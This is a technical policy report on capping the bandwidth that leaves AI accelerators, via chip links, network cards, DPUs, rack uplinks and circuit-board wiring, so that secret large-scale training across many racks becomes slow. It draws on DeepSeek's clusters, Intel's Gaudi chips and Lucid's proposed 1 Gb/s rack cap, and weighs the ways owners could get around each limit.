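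1. NVIDIA's driver fixes a block of accelerator memory in place and gives its addresses to the network card's driver.
2. The card sends read requests to those addresses, in the same way as it would read the host's memory.
3. The accelerator's PCIe controller replies with the data.
4. The card puts the data into network packets and sends them. At the other end, a second card writes the data into another accelerator's memory.

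Fixing the memory in place can take milliseconds, so software usually leaves it fixed and reuses it for later transfers. The main restriction is that the accelerator and the network card must connect to the same PCIe root complex, the part of the host system that joins PCIe devices.

The host processor doesn't have to start each transfer either. Zhao and colleagues use a feature that lets the accelerator write its own instructions to the network card and signal it to begin the transfer. A monitoring program on the host could therefore miss the traffic unless it read the card's counters.

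The card also starts the reads in step 2, so the accelerator sends the outgoing data as replies to the card's requests. A limiter that counted only the transfers an accelerator starts would miss these replies.

### A cluster that began without NVLink

DeepSeek's earlier cluster shows that a developer can build a large cluster without NVLink. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company built it in 2021 from 10,000 plug-in A100s. Each server had eight accelerators and a single 200 Gb/s network card, which gave each accelerator about 3 GB/s of bandwidth out of the server.

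Direct transfers worked poorly in these servers because of a limitation in their host processors, so the team wrote software that used the host's memory instead. Each accelerator copied its gradients there, the host processor added the eight lists, and the network card sent only the total. In tests on 16 to 1,440 accelerators, this method moved 6.3–8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6–4.8 GB/s for NVIDIA's standard communication library.

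That was enough for the models of the time. An and colleagues kept nearly 88% of the ideal speed-up when they went from 32 to 512 accelerators to train an image-recognition model. But the model was small, and the team added NVLink bridges between pairs of accelerators when it started training large language models. The cluster is good evidence that developers can join thousands of accelerators without NVLink, but weaker evidence that they can train a large language model that way.

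### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, whose reduced NVLinks carry 200 GB/s per direction, of which about 160 GB/s is usable. Each server also had eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards, one per accelerator. The reference H100 server has the same number of cards at the same speed, so NVIDIA's cut to NVLink bandwidth did not affect them. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that the cards were there "to compensate" for the slower NVLinks.

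The cards carried much more than gradients. In most layers of this mixture-of-experts model, each token uses eight of 256 specialised "experts", plus one that every token shares. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 accelerators in eight servers, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so tokens had to travel between servers at almost every layer. Without countermeasures, the accelerators would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

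DeepSeek made several changes to keep this traffic manageable:

- It avoided tensor parallelism during training, which works badly over slow NVLinks. This required careful savings of memory elsewhere.
- It limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right accelerators inside. In the worst case without this limit, a token's eight experts would be in eight different servers, which would double the InfiniBand traffic.
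- It scheduled the work so that accelerators calculated on one batch while they sent data for another, which hid nearly all of the communication time.
- It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, and returned the results at 16 bits.

These changes required DeepSeek to set aside 20 of each accelerator's 132 processing blocks, about 15%, to manage communication. The main training run still took less than two months and used 2.66 million accelerator-hours. Zhao and colleagues report that the accelerators reached about 44% of their theoretical maximum for 16-bit calculations. That figure somewhat overstates how efficiently the run used the accelerators, because DeepSeek did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, for which the maximum is twice as high.

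### What the DeepSeek run says about link caps

The run is strong evidence that a cut like the H800's doesn't prevent large-scale training if the network cards stay at full speed. The cut also doesn't seem to have determined the size of the cluster. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 accelerators, but the company deployed only about 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues blame on "policy and regulatory constraints."

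It's unclear how much the cut slowed DeepSeek, because the company published no comparison with H100s. Some of its changes would also have been useful on accelerators without the cut. DeepSeek still relied on the H800's NVLinks, which were about four times as fast as its network cards, to distribute tokens inside each server, so the run doesn't show that NVLink is unnecessary.

Nor does the run show that a cap on all of an accelerator's outside traffic would fail. Its published details allow a rough estimate of what such a cap would have done. Each training step took about 20 seconds and covered 62.9 million tokens, or 30,720 per accelerator. There were 58 mixture-of-experts layers. At each one, a token sent about 7.2 KB to each of up to four servers and got 14.3 KB back, and the backward half of the training step roughly doubled the total:

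30,720 × 58 × 4 × 21.5 KB × 2 ≈ 306 GB per accelerator

This is an upper estimate, because some of a token's experts may be in its own server. At the 40 GB/s that DeepSeek's cards achieved in practice, the transfer takes about 8 seconds, which fits within a step. At 1 GB/s per accelerator, it would take five minutes and make training about fifteen times slower, short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart aim for. DeepSeek could also have rearranged the model so that tokens stayed inside a pod and only gradients left it.

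Ordinary use of the model also depended on the network cards. DeepSeek's smallest deployment for generating answers used 320 accelerators in 40 servers, which exchanged tokens directly over InfiniBand. That is more accelerators than the Bureau's example would allow in one set. A strict cap on every card would have stopped this deployment, so the cap would have to apply at the boundary of the whole pod instead.

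### Newer accelerators with no NVLink

Some of NVIDIA's current data-centre products have no NVLink to cap. Lenovo Press lists the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, an accelerator with 96 GB of memory, as having a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection and no NVLink support.

Servers built around it use network cards to connect the accelerators. In NVIDIA's recommended design, two accelerators share an 800 Gb/s card, so each gets 50 GB/s, the same as an H100 in the reference server. NVIDIA's communication library sends all traffic between accelerators through the network, even when both are in the same server. In older designs, two accelerators attached to different host processors could exchange data at 25 GB/s at most.

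Cisco (2025) describes a similar system for up to 96 accelerators in 12 servers. Buyers can choose the RTX PRO 6000 or the older L40S, neither of which can use NVLink, or a version of the H200 that can be linked in groups of four with an NVLink bridge. Cisco considers the network cards that carry traffic between accelerators optional for customers who only run models, but recommends at least 200 Gb/s (25 GB/s) per accelerator for training and fine-tuning.

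These accelerators are less suited to the largest training runs than an H100 or GB200, because traffic that would normally use NVLink has to share the slower network. But a rule that capped only NVLink would not affect them.

### Capping the PCIe port

The obvious fix is to cap the accelerator's PCIe port too. Data leaves an H100 over either NVLink or PCIe, so a limiter on the PCIe port would apply to everything the network cards read from the accelerator.

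A cap on this port would also limit a lot of other traffic. The host uses the same port to send models and users' requests and to collect the answers. NVIDIA also lets storage drives read and write accelerator memory directly. The limiter would therefore need to identify data bound for accelerators outside the pod, and little information is available at the port for doing so.

Each PCIe read request does identify the device that sent it. A limiter could use this to count the network card's reads and exempt those of the host and the storage drives. There are at least three problems with this:

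- One card can do several jobs. In DeepSeek's earlier cluster, each server's only network card carried both gradients and files from shared storage. The PCIe port can see which card is asking for data, but not where the card will send it.
- The host can pass data on. An and colleagues' method first copied gradients to the host's memory, so the port would have seen only ordinary traffic with the host. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists this route as a way around link caps, and the earlier cluster shows that it works with more than a thousand accelerators.
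- Shared storage can also act as a relay. One server can save its gradients there for another to read. Servers in the earlier cluster could each write to shared storage at more than 10 GB/s.

The host processor has more information than the port, but that may still not be enough. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the processor can detect its own server's PCIe devices and network cards but may lack information about how the rest of the cluster is connected.

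A safe PCIe cap would therefore have to count all traffic, so it would slow model loading as well as gradient transfers. The table below assumes that a pod of 72 accelerators loads one copy of a 671-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, with every accelerator loading an equal share at the same time. It also assumes that the cap applies in both directions.

| PCIe cap per accelerator | Time to load the model (671 GB) | Time to send its gradients (1.34 TB) |
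|---|---|---|
| None (63 GB/s) | 0.15 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 9 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 4 MB/s | 39 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 1.7 MB/s | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 KB/s | 108 days | 216 days |

Loading a model always takes half as long as sending its gradients, because the gradients use 16 bits per parameter. No single rate can therefore block gradient traffic and keep loading fast. The cap works only because ordinary training sends gradients every few seconds, while an owner might load a new model once a week. At 4 MB/s, loading would take 39 minutes, which would be annoying but tolerable.

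Many owners would wait longer than the times in the table. If they filled each accelerator's 80 GB of memory with different data, loading at 4 MB/s would take 5.6 hours. They would also have to reload after a power cut, or whenever they switched between models that didn't fit in memory together.

A cap on outgoing data alone would solve most of the loading problem, but some ordinary traffic is outgoing. When a model answers a user, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache to avoid calculating them again. Operators often move the cache to the host's memory while the user is idle. According to Zhao and colleagues, bringing caches back can use tens of gigabytes per second, enough to fill the PCIe connection.

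DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 70 KB per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 7 GB. An uncapped H100 could move that to the host in about a tenth of a second. With outgoing data capped at 4 MB/s, the transfer would take 29 minutes. The operator could leave the cache on the accelerator or recalculate it later, but either would raise the cost of long conversations. Llama 3.1 405B needs about seven times as much cache per token.

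Scher and Thiergart suggest that input and output limits should each depend on what a pod's owner claims to use it for. For example, a pod used to generate long answers could work with a very low output limit. A permanent cap would have to fix both limits before anyone knew how the pod would be used.

### Fast links to the host processor

A limiter on NVLink and PCIe ports would also leave NVLink-C2C uncapped. This is the chip-to-chip link between some accelerators and NVIDIA's own host processors. In Grace Hopper, which pairs an H100-class accelerator with a Grace processor, the link carries 450 GB/s per direction, about seven times as much as the H100's PCIe connection.

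The accelerator could copy its gradients to the processor's memory over NVLink-C2C, and a network card attached to the processor could send them from there, limited only by the card's speed.

Capping NVLink-C2C at a few megabytes per second would defeat its purpose, which is to let the accelerator use the processor's memory almost as an extension of its own. A better solution is to treat the processor and accelerator as a unit and cap the data leaving the pair. The limiter would then also have to cover every PCIe port on the processor.

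This problem is likely to grow. Zhao and colleagues found that PCIe often slows large transfers between host processors and accelerators, and they ask manufacturers to connect them with NVLink or something similar. They would also like network-card circuits to be placed in the same package as the accelerator and connected to it without ordinary PCIe. Outside traffic would then bypass the PCIe port, but the accelerator's manufacturer would also control the network connection and could build a limiter into it.

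### Accelerators with Ethernet on the die

Intel's Gaudi accelerators already have their network ports on the die. According to Intel (2023), each Gaudi 2 has 24 Ethernet ports of 100 Gb/s each and, in a standard eight-accelerator server, uses 21 of them to reach its seven neighbours. That leaves three per accelerator, or 24 for the whole server, to connect to other servers. The same kind of port serves both the scale-up and scale-out networks.

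A cap on the die is more attractive for Gaudi 2 than for an H100, because one token bucket could count the traffic from all 24 ports and no separate network card would be needed to reach other servers. PCIe would still need a limit, because Gaudi 2 has a 16-lane PCIe 4.0 connection that carries about 32 GB/s per direction.

Intel reduced the number of ports on the Gaudi 2 accelerator it sells in China but left the PCIe connection alone. *Tom's Hardware* reported in "Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market" that the Chinese model, the HL-225B, has 21 ports instead of 24. Intel's datasheet confirms the number and adds that customers can connect several servers "via PCI-e using an external NIC".

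| | Standard Gaudi 2 | Gaudi 2 for China |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet ports on the die | 24 | 21 |
| Ethernet bandwidth per direction | 300 GB/s | 262.5 GB/s |
| Ethernet and PCIe, both directions added | 664 GB/s | 589 GB/s |
| Connection to other servers | Three ports on the die (37.5 GB/s) | Network card over PCIe (up to about 32 GB/s) |

With PCIe included, 21 is the largest number of ports that stays below the 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s. It also allows three ports for each of the seven neighbours, so Intel could leave the connections inside the server unchanged. The three ports it removed led outside the server, but removing them is a weak bandwidth cap because a fast enough network card could replace about 85% of their capacity.

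Both datasheets call the processor HL-2080, so Intel probably disabled or disconnected the three ports instead of designing a new die. The datasheets don't explain how.

Gaudi 3 keeps the same layout with faster ports. Intel lists 24 ports of 200 Gb/s each, with 21 for the scale-up network. The other three give each accelerator 75 GB/s for traffic to other servers. Intel also announced two versions for China, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China*, it did not disclose their performance.

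A permanent cap on a Gaudi would still have to leave traffic inside the pod at full speed. The simplest design would exempt the 21 ports that connect to neighbouring accelerators and limit the other three, along with PCIe. But all 24 are Ethernet ports, and the accelerator comes on a standard module that fits boards from different manufacturers. On a board that connected the exempt ports to an ordinary Ethernet switch, a Gaudi 2 could send 262.5 GB/s to other servers without passing through the limiter. The exemption would be safe only if each port checked the identity of the device at the other end, or if the owner couldn't change the wiring.

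## Limiting bandwidth at network cards and rack uplinks

Network cards carry most of the traffic between servers, so a cap could go in the cards or on the uplink, the cable that joins a server or rack to the rest of the cluster. Suitable equipment already exists, works with accelerators already in use, and can limit traffic to far lower rates than disabling lanes can. The main drawback is that an owner can bypass the cap by swapping a card or moving a cable.

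### A card built for a low speed

The simplest way to limit bandwidth is to use a network card that has no fast circuits. If a port's circuits support only 1 Gb/s, no firmware can make it run faster, and there is no counter, clock or stored setting to protect.

Two older Ethernet speeds also fit the proposed caps. The original 10 Mb/s is the top of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's suggested default range, and 1 Gb/s is the cap proposed for a 72-accelerator rack.

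The main low Ethernet speeds are ten times apart, so a regulator would have few rates to choose from. A slow port also limits both directions equally, which makes models slow to load. It limits only its own traffic, so a rack of 18 server trays, each with its own 1 Gb/s card, could send 18 Gb/s. Capping the whole rack at 1 Gb/s would require a single slow port, with a switch behind it to connect the trays.

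### A fast card with a lower setting

Most data-centre cards can run at several speeds. According to NVIDIA's *Linking DGXs, Switches, ConnectX-7 & ConnectX-8 Adapters, and BlueField-3 DPUs Overview*, the switch and the card negotiate the speed of a connection, and many transceivers (the modules that drive the cable) can drop to a slower speed. An owner could slow a card by changing its settings or plugging it into a slower switch port, and could undo either change just as easily. Many cards can also limit the rate of outgoing packets in much finer steps, but software on the host usually sets that limit.

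A manufacturer could put the limit in the card's firmware instead. Owners have raised the speed of some older network cards by installing different firmware, which shows that a card sold as slow can contain the same circuits as a faster one.

Signed firmware makes a bandwidth cap harder to remove. NVIDIA's current cards run only firmware that the company has digitally signed, so an owner can't write a faster version. But the signature shows only who made the firmware. If the manufacturer signs separate versions for slow and fast models that share the same circuits, the slow card must also reject the fast card's version. Owners usually install the updates themselves. Cisco's (2026) guide to one of its AI servers, for example, lists NVIDIA's BlueField-3 cards among the components that administrators update from within the host's operating system.

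### A DPU that limits traffic independently of the host

A DPU runs its own operating system on its own processors, so it can enforce a limit that the host's software can't change. Outgoing data goes through three steps:

1. The card collects data from the host's memory or directly from an accelerator.
2. Circuits on the card read each packet's header and find the rule that applies to it.
3. A rate limiter, such as a token bucket, sends the packet, delays it or drops it.

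The DPU can cap traffic at almost any rate, and the cap can differ for incoming and outgoing data. The DPU can also read each packet's destination, which an accelerator's PCIe port can't do. It could exempt traffic to a storage server, but that server could then pass gradients on to another rack, so it is safer to count every packet toward the cap.

The limit is independent of the host only if the DPU is configured that way. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* covers a "zero trust" deployment, which is meant to keep the host from controlling the card. BlueField-3 can also run in "NIC mode", where it acts as an ordinary network card, as it did in the tests described in Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*. Anyone who can change the mode, or log in to the DPU as its administrator, can remove the limit.

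Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, built a prototype of such a limit in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the prototype used DPUs to limit bandwidth at the server tray level, and they cite its success as evidence that the approach is viable. They give no measurements, so their account doesn't show how low the prototype kept bandwidth or how well it would resist an attack.

Amodo's traffic-hashing tests suggest that a DPU could limit bandwidth fast enough. Hashing computes a short fingerprint of each packet so that an inspector can later check what crossed a link. The fastest method on the BlueField-3 DPU handled about 162 Gb/s, well short of the 400 Gb/s target, but a rate limiter does much less work because it only counts each packet's bytes. A cap would also make hashing easier, since a link held to 1 Gb/s carries less than a hundredth of the traffic the DPU could hash.

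The larger problem is that most of the traffic between accelerators doesn't go through the DPU. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes a rack of 72 GB300 accelerators in 18 trays, each with one DPU and four 800 Gb/s network cards. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware*, the DPU serves the storage and management network, while the other cards serve the network between accelerators. The DPU has two 400 Gb/s ports but can carry only about 480 Gb/s in total. The table assumes one management port per tray.

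| Exit from a GB300 rack | Per tray | Whole rack | Compared with a 1 Gb/s rack cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four network cards for accelerator traffic | 3,200 Gb/s | 57,600 Gb/s | 57,600 times |
| One DPU | about 480 Gb/s | about 8,600 Gb/s | 8,600 times |
| One management port | 1 Gb/s | 18 Gb/s | 18 times |

A limit in the DPU alone would miss about 87% of the tray's network bandwidth. AMD's Helios rack also uses separate cards for the two jobs. An owner who runs only models that fit inside one rack could remove the four faster cards from each tray, because NVLink already connects the accelerators. All the remaining fast network traffic would then pass through the rack's 18 DPUs. Keeping the rack within 1 Gb/s would limit each DPU to about 56 Mb/s, and a busy tray couldn't use an idle tray's share unless the DPUs coordinated.

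### A device on the uplink

A separate device on the rack's uplink can apply one bandwidth cap to the whole rack. It receives packets, counts them, and sends them on no faster than the cap allows. Traffic within the rack doesn't pass through the device, so it stays at full speed.

Every packet on the cable passes through the limiter, but the limiter usually can't identify which accelerator produced the data. It doesn't need to read the packets' contents, so the owner can encrypt everything, which makes the limiter easier for two rival governments to accept. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests that each side could build its own limiter and the data centre could install both on the same cable. The stricter limiter would set the speed, and a secret flaw in one wouldn't remove the other's limit.

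Unlike a limiter, a network tap copies traffic for an inspector but can't slow it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. Taps on its internal traffic would cost more, about 0.2–1.5%, because that traffic is much faster and can't tolerate delay. A rack uplink is an internal link, but much cheaper equipment can handle its traffic once a cap limits it to 1 Gb/s.

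| Place for the limit | What it counts | Available rates | What it takes to raise the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card built for a low speed | Traffic through that card | A few fixed Ethernet speeds | A different card |
| Fast card with a lower setting | Traffic through that card | The card's supported speeds, or finer steps for outgoing data | Host software or different firmware |
| DPU | Traffic through that DPU, by destination if needed | Almost any | Control of the DPU, or a different card |
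| Device on the uplink | Everything on that cable | Almost any | Control of the device, or another cable |

### Other ways out of the server

All four limits fail if data can leave by another route. The NVIDIA guide to linking DGX systems shows that an H100 server has four PCIe connectors for more network cards and DPUs, in addition to the eight network chips that serve its accelerators. One extra 400 Gb/s card could send data 400 times as fast as a 1 Gb/s rack cap allows.

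Management ports are slower, and accelerator data would have to go through the server's small management processor to reach them, but a cap this low still has to include their bandwidth.

Data can also leave a rack on removable drives. Amodo gives the storage in a GB200 system as 15 TB. Carrying that much data out once a day would average 174 MB/s, more than the 125 MB/s that a 1 Gb/s uplink can carry.

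An accelerator could refuse to exchange data with any network card that fails a cryptographic check. The host processor would have to run the same check, because the accelerator must also exchange data with the host, which could pass that data to an unapproved card. The manufacturer could instead leave extra connectors off the circuit board, or inspectors could look for extra cards and cables.

Lucid's design relies on inspection and calls for cameras, sealed server enclosures, random visits and measures against wireless networking. Inspectors would open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps instead of bandwidth caps, but the taps must also cover every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world.

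### Lucid's 1 Gb/s rack cap

Lucid published the most detailed design for an uplink cap in August 2026. Lucid is a start-up that sells related technology for verifying the use of AI chips, so it has a commercial interest in such proposals. An AI research tool based on Claude Fable generated the calculations in the appendix. Lucid had not built the design or let anyone attack it before publishing.

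The design applies to racks that run finished models. Each rack of 72 GB200 accelerators becomes a pod that is just large enough for the biggest permitted model, which Lucid assumes has 6 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill 6 TB of the accelerators' 13.5 TB of memory. The rest holds users' conversations and intermediate results.

To set the cap, the analysis asks how much outside traffic such a rack could use if it worked at full capacity:

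- **Incoming text.** The rack can read about 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token this is 1.8 MB/s, or 5–6 MB/s with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting.
- **Incoming images.** Images need 50–150 bytes for each token the model reads, so a workload dominated by them could reach 30–60 MB/s.
- **Outgoing data.** The rack can write about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1–2 MB/s with formatting. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare documents, could raise this to 10 MB/s.

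The proposed cap is 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute, which is at least twice the highest estimate. The estimates for outgoing traffic leave out generated images, but a peak of about 25 MB/s for those would still fit under the cap.

The second part of the design is a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack. Racks can't contact one another directly, and users can't choose which rack processes their requests. Without these restrictions, a developer could place different parts of a large model in different racks and send intermediate results from one to the next.

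### Where the 350-fold slowdown comes from

Lucid estimates that secretly training a model ten times larger than the permitted one would take at least 350 times as many accelerators, or 350 times as long. The estimate depends heavily on memory. Training needs space for gradients and other working data as well as the parameters. At 8 bytes per parameter, a model with 60 trillion parameters needs 480 TB, while a rack has 30.5 TB, even counting the host processors' memory. One copy of the model would therefore fill 16 racks.

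The best method the analysis considers divides the model's layers among the 16 racks. Each token's intermediate results cross 15 boundaries between racks on the way forward and 15 on the way back. Each crossing transfers about 32 KB, or 8 KB if the developer can compress the data fourfold without harming training. Without a cap, each rack would process 12,000 tokens per second.

The random router wastes most of the deliveries. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that can use a given result, so 15 of every 16 attempts go to the wrong rack and use up its incoming allowance. The slowdown is the traffic that training needs divided by the useful traffic that gets through:

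12,000 × 30 × 8,192 bytes ÷ (125 MB/s ÷ 16) ≈ 377

Lucid rounds this down. Ordinary training would be slowed much more. If 36 racks each held part of the model using only accelerator memory, a rack would have to send 3.3 TB of gradients per step. That would take more than seven hours at 125 MB/s, compared with nine seconds of computing.

The same formula gives quite different answers when the assumptions change:

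| Assumptions for a 60-trillion-parameter model | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Random routing, no compression | about 1,500 times |
| Random routing, fourfold compression | about 370 times |
| Random routing, eightfold compression and unusually narrow layers | about 140 times |
| Fourfold compression, but the developer can defeat the random routing | about 25 times |

Nobody has shown that fourfold compression works for training at this scale, and the analysis ignores faults and idle time, so 370 may well be too low for this method. But the figure could be below 350 under some assumptions. The bandwidth cap contributes only a factor of about 25, and the router contributes the other factor of 16.

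The router's contribution is also easier to lose. If the owner decides which racks sit behind which router, a whole group of racks can hold the same layers, and a random choice among them does not hinder the owner. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly, since the protection lasts only as long as the reshuffling continues. Moving the training data to match a new arrangement would take 30 to 70 hours per rack at the capped speed.

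### Smaller models and ordinary users

The slowdown applies only to models much larger than a rack can hold. At 8 bytes per parameter, a rack has enough memory to train a model of about 3.8 trillion parameters on its own. Lucid argues that the cap and the router would still keep developers from combining many racks efficiently, but doesn't claim that they would prevent training inside one rack.

That seems too optimistic for DiLoCo, since a 1 Gb/s cap would slow DiLoCo training of a 671-billion-parameter model by only about a factor of three. Random routing hardly helps, because every rack needs the same averaged update, so it doesn't matter which rack a message reaches. A developer content with a model of that size would face a much weaker barrier than the headline figure implies.

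Ordinary users would notice the random routing more than the bandwidth cap. Operators normally reuse a conversation's KV cache when the user replies. With random routing, the next message will probably reach a different rack, which must process the whole conversation again. For 100,000 tokens, that takes about 0.22 seconds of the entire rack's capacity. An AI agent that makes a hundred web searches in such a conversation would use about 22 seconds, because each search result comes back as a new request. Lucid acknowledges this overhead and says it needs more research.

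Operators would also have to run searches, code and other tools outside the rack. Some operators now use one group of accelerators to read prompts and another to write answers. Moving the 7 GB cache of a long DeepSeek-V3 conversation between racks would take 56 seconds at the capped speed, so both groups would have to be in the same rack.

Lucid planned to build a working version in the months after publication and let outsiders attack it. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a testbed that Lucid runs with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. These tests could show whether the router and limiter work as intended, but a few racks of H100s can't show how well compression works on a 60-trillion-parameter model.

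### Loading a model through the cap

A rack under Lucid's cap would take more than half a day to load the permitted model:

6 TB ÷ 125 MB/s = 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours

The table shows the same calculation for other Ethernet speeds, along with Lucid's estimate for random routing and fourfold compression. This estimate is inversely proportional to the cap.

| Uplink | Fast enough for a fully used rack? | Time to load 6 TB | Slowdown of secret training |
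|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | No | 56 days | about 37,000 times |
| 100 Mb/s | Text only | 5.6 days | about 3,700 times |
| 1 Gb/s | Text and images | 13 hours | about 370 times |
| 10 Gb/s | Yes | 80 minutes | about 37 times |
| 400 Gb/s | Yes | 2 minutes | none |

A rack could keep answering users with its old model during the thirteen hours it takes to load a new one. Text requests use only about a twentieth of the incoming allowance, so the rack could download the new model at the same time into its host processors' memory, which totals about 17 TB. Power cuts are a bigger problem because the 4 TB of fast storage in Lucid's example rack can't hold the 6 TB model, so the rack would have to download it all again. More storage would solve this but would also give a secret training run more room, so Lucid proposes that inspectors limit it.

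An inspector could speed up loading by opening a fast connection only for the trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. The inspector might also want proof that the rack isn't keeping data from a secret training run. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests one way to get it. The rack fills its memory with data computed from a number that the inspector supplies, and must then return randomly chosen pieces too quickly to have recalculated them. From tests on smaller hardware, Amodo estimates that this process would take 43 minutes for a GB200 tray if the disks were left out, and more than 24 hours if they were included. If the disks were removed, a wipe followed by a fast load would therefore be much quicker than waiting 13 hours.

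Any exception of this kind needs a fast path that someone can open, and whoever controls that path can lift the cap. Setting a different limit for each direction would avoid this problem. If the rack could receive data at full speed but send only 8 MB/s, the model would load in minutes, and by Lucid's formula the 60-trillion-parameter run would still be about 370 times slower, even without a random router. Text answers would fit within the limit because they need only 1–2 MB/s, but images or large numbers of embeddings might not.

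If incoming data is not capped, a developer with accelerators outside the inspected racks could train a model there and use the racks to generate its training data. That data is mostly text, so it fits easily through a slow outgoing link. Each model update would reach the racks in minutes, instead of the 13 hours it would take over a capped incoming link. The usefulness of an incoming limit depends on how much uncontrolled computing power a developer could find elsewhere.

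### Readiness and permanence

Ansari rates hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or functional prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them.

By these definitions, a limit outside the accelerator is near-term. Rate limiters, DPUs and slow Ethernet ports are already on the market, and the remaining work is to combine them, secure them and find every other way data can leave. Amodo's prototype makes some progress on this. A cap inside the chip that must also recognise the members of its pod is close to speculative, because nobody has shown a complete design. A plain fixed-rate limiter in the chip is further along, since Ma and colleagues have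 simulated a similar circuit, but it would still need research and a new generation of chips.

The scale measures whether engineers can build a mechanism, not whether it would last. Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, much as nuclear inspectors use seals. This is a sensible standard for an uplink device under a treaty. But evidence of tampering restrains an owner only if someone checks for it, so the cap lasts only as long as inspections continue.

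A network card or uplink device built for 1 Gb/s will never run faster, whatever firmware the owner installs. But the accelerators behind it keep their full-speed PCIe connections, so an owner can get the full bandwidth back by replacing the device. An external limit therefore counts as permanent only if the accelerators can't work without it. They could check for an approved uplink device before they start, but that requires changing the accelerators, as it does with approved switches. The alternative is to fix the slow port to the same circuit board as the accelerators and leave out every other connection.

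## Limiting bandwidth through circuit board design

Data can only follow the wires that a circuit board provides, so a board designer can limit bandwidth by leaving some wires out, and no firmware update can put them back. But the accelerators on such a board are ordinary full-speed chips, and an owner can restore their full bandwidth by moving them to a fully wired board. The limit is therefore permanent only if the accelerators cannot be used on another board.

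### Who designs the wiring

A 16-lane PCIe connection needs 64 signal wires because each lane uses a pair in each direction. The board's designers choose where those wires lead, how many lanes reach each slot, and whether a network card plugs in or is soldered on.

In a typical eight-accelerator server, these decisions are spread across at least two boards. The baseboard holds the accelerators and determines which NVLinks lead to which switch. A second board carries PCIe from the accelerators to the network cards, drives and host processors. ServeTheHome, a server review website, found two 97-lane PCIe switch chips on the second board of an older Inspur machine, along with connectors to the baseboard.

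Different companies often design the two boards. In Inspur's A100 server, according to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA makes the accelerator assembly, while Inspur designs the cooling, chassis, and data and power delivery around it. NVIDIA could therefore leave out NVLink wires without a server maker's help, but every server maker would have to cooperate to limit traffic leaving the server.

Server makers also design these parts to be replaced separately. Lenovo's *SXM5 GPU Model components*, a service manual for a server with H100-type modules, has separate replacement instructions for the accelerator, its baseboard, the PCIe switch board and the card that holds the network ports. If a manufacturer capped only one of these boards, an owner might be able to remove the cap just by installing an uncapped spare.

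### Plug-in cards and modules

Manufacturers sell accelerators either as plug-in cards, which fit a standard PCIe slot, or as modules, which mount on a shared baseboard. Lenovo Press lists the A800 in both forms:

| | Plug-in card | Module on a four-accelerator board |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, per direction | 32 GB/s | 32 GB/s |
| NVLink, per direction | 200 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| NVLink wiring | A removable bridge between two cards | Through the baseboard |
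| Maximum power | 300 W | 500 W |
| Where it fits | Standard slots with enough power and cooling | Baseboards with matching connectors |

A plug-in card is much easier to move, so a narrow slot in the server barely restrains the card's owner. Leaving wires off the card itself works better, because the limit then moves with the card to any server. The same is true of a module, which has its own small circuit board under the chip. A manufacturer that wants a board limit to last should put it on the card or module wherever possible.

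### What each board limit stops

| Limit | Traffic it stops | Traffic it misses | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwired accelerator links | NVLink to neighbours | PCIe and network cards | Slower answers from models that span several accelerators |
| Narrow PCIe slots | Most bulk traffic through those slots | NVLink and other slots | Slower loading and transfers to the host |
| Missing outside connectors | Traffic that would use those connectors | Every remaining connector | Fewer ways to expand the system |
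| No spare slots | Traffic through added network cards | Cards already installed | No upgrades or extra drives |
| Soldered low-speed network chip | Fast traffic through that network port | Slots, drive connectors and management ports | Slow model loading, and a failed chip means a new board |

Narrow slots, like disabled lanes, can't cap bandwidth below that of a single lane, which is about 3.9 GB/s for PCIe 5.0. How much they slow users down depends on the workload. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Mining Version of RTX 2080 Ti Crippled By PCIe Lanes* describes a card that has plenty of processing power but runs games badly because it has so few lanes.

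Language models can tolerate a narrow slot much better. In July 2026, a user of NVIDIA's forum ran GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, on eight former mining cards with PCIe connections of about 1 GB/s each. According to the thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, the system processed 2,675 input tokens per second and generated 30. Each card held a different group of layers and passed only intermediate results to the next. If the intermediate results take about 14 KB per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, passing them on at 2,675 tokens per second needs only 38 MB/s.

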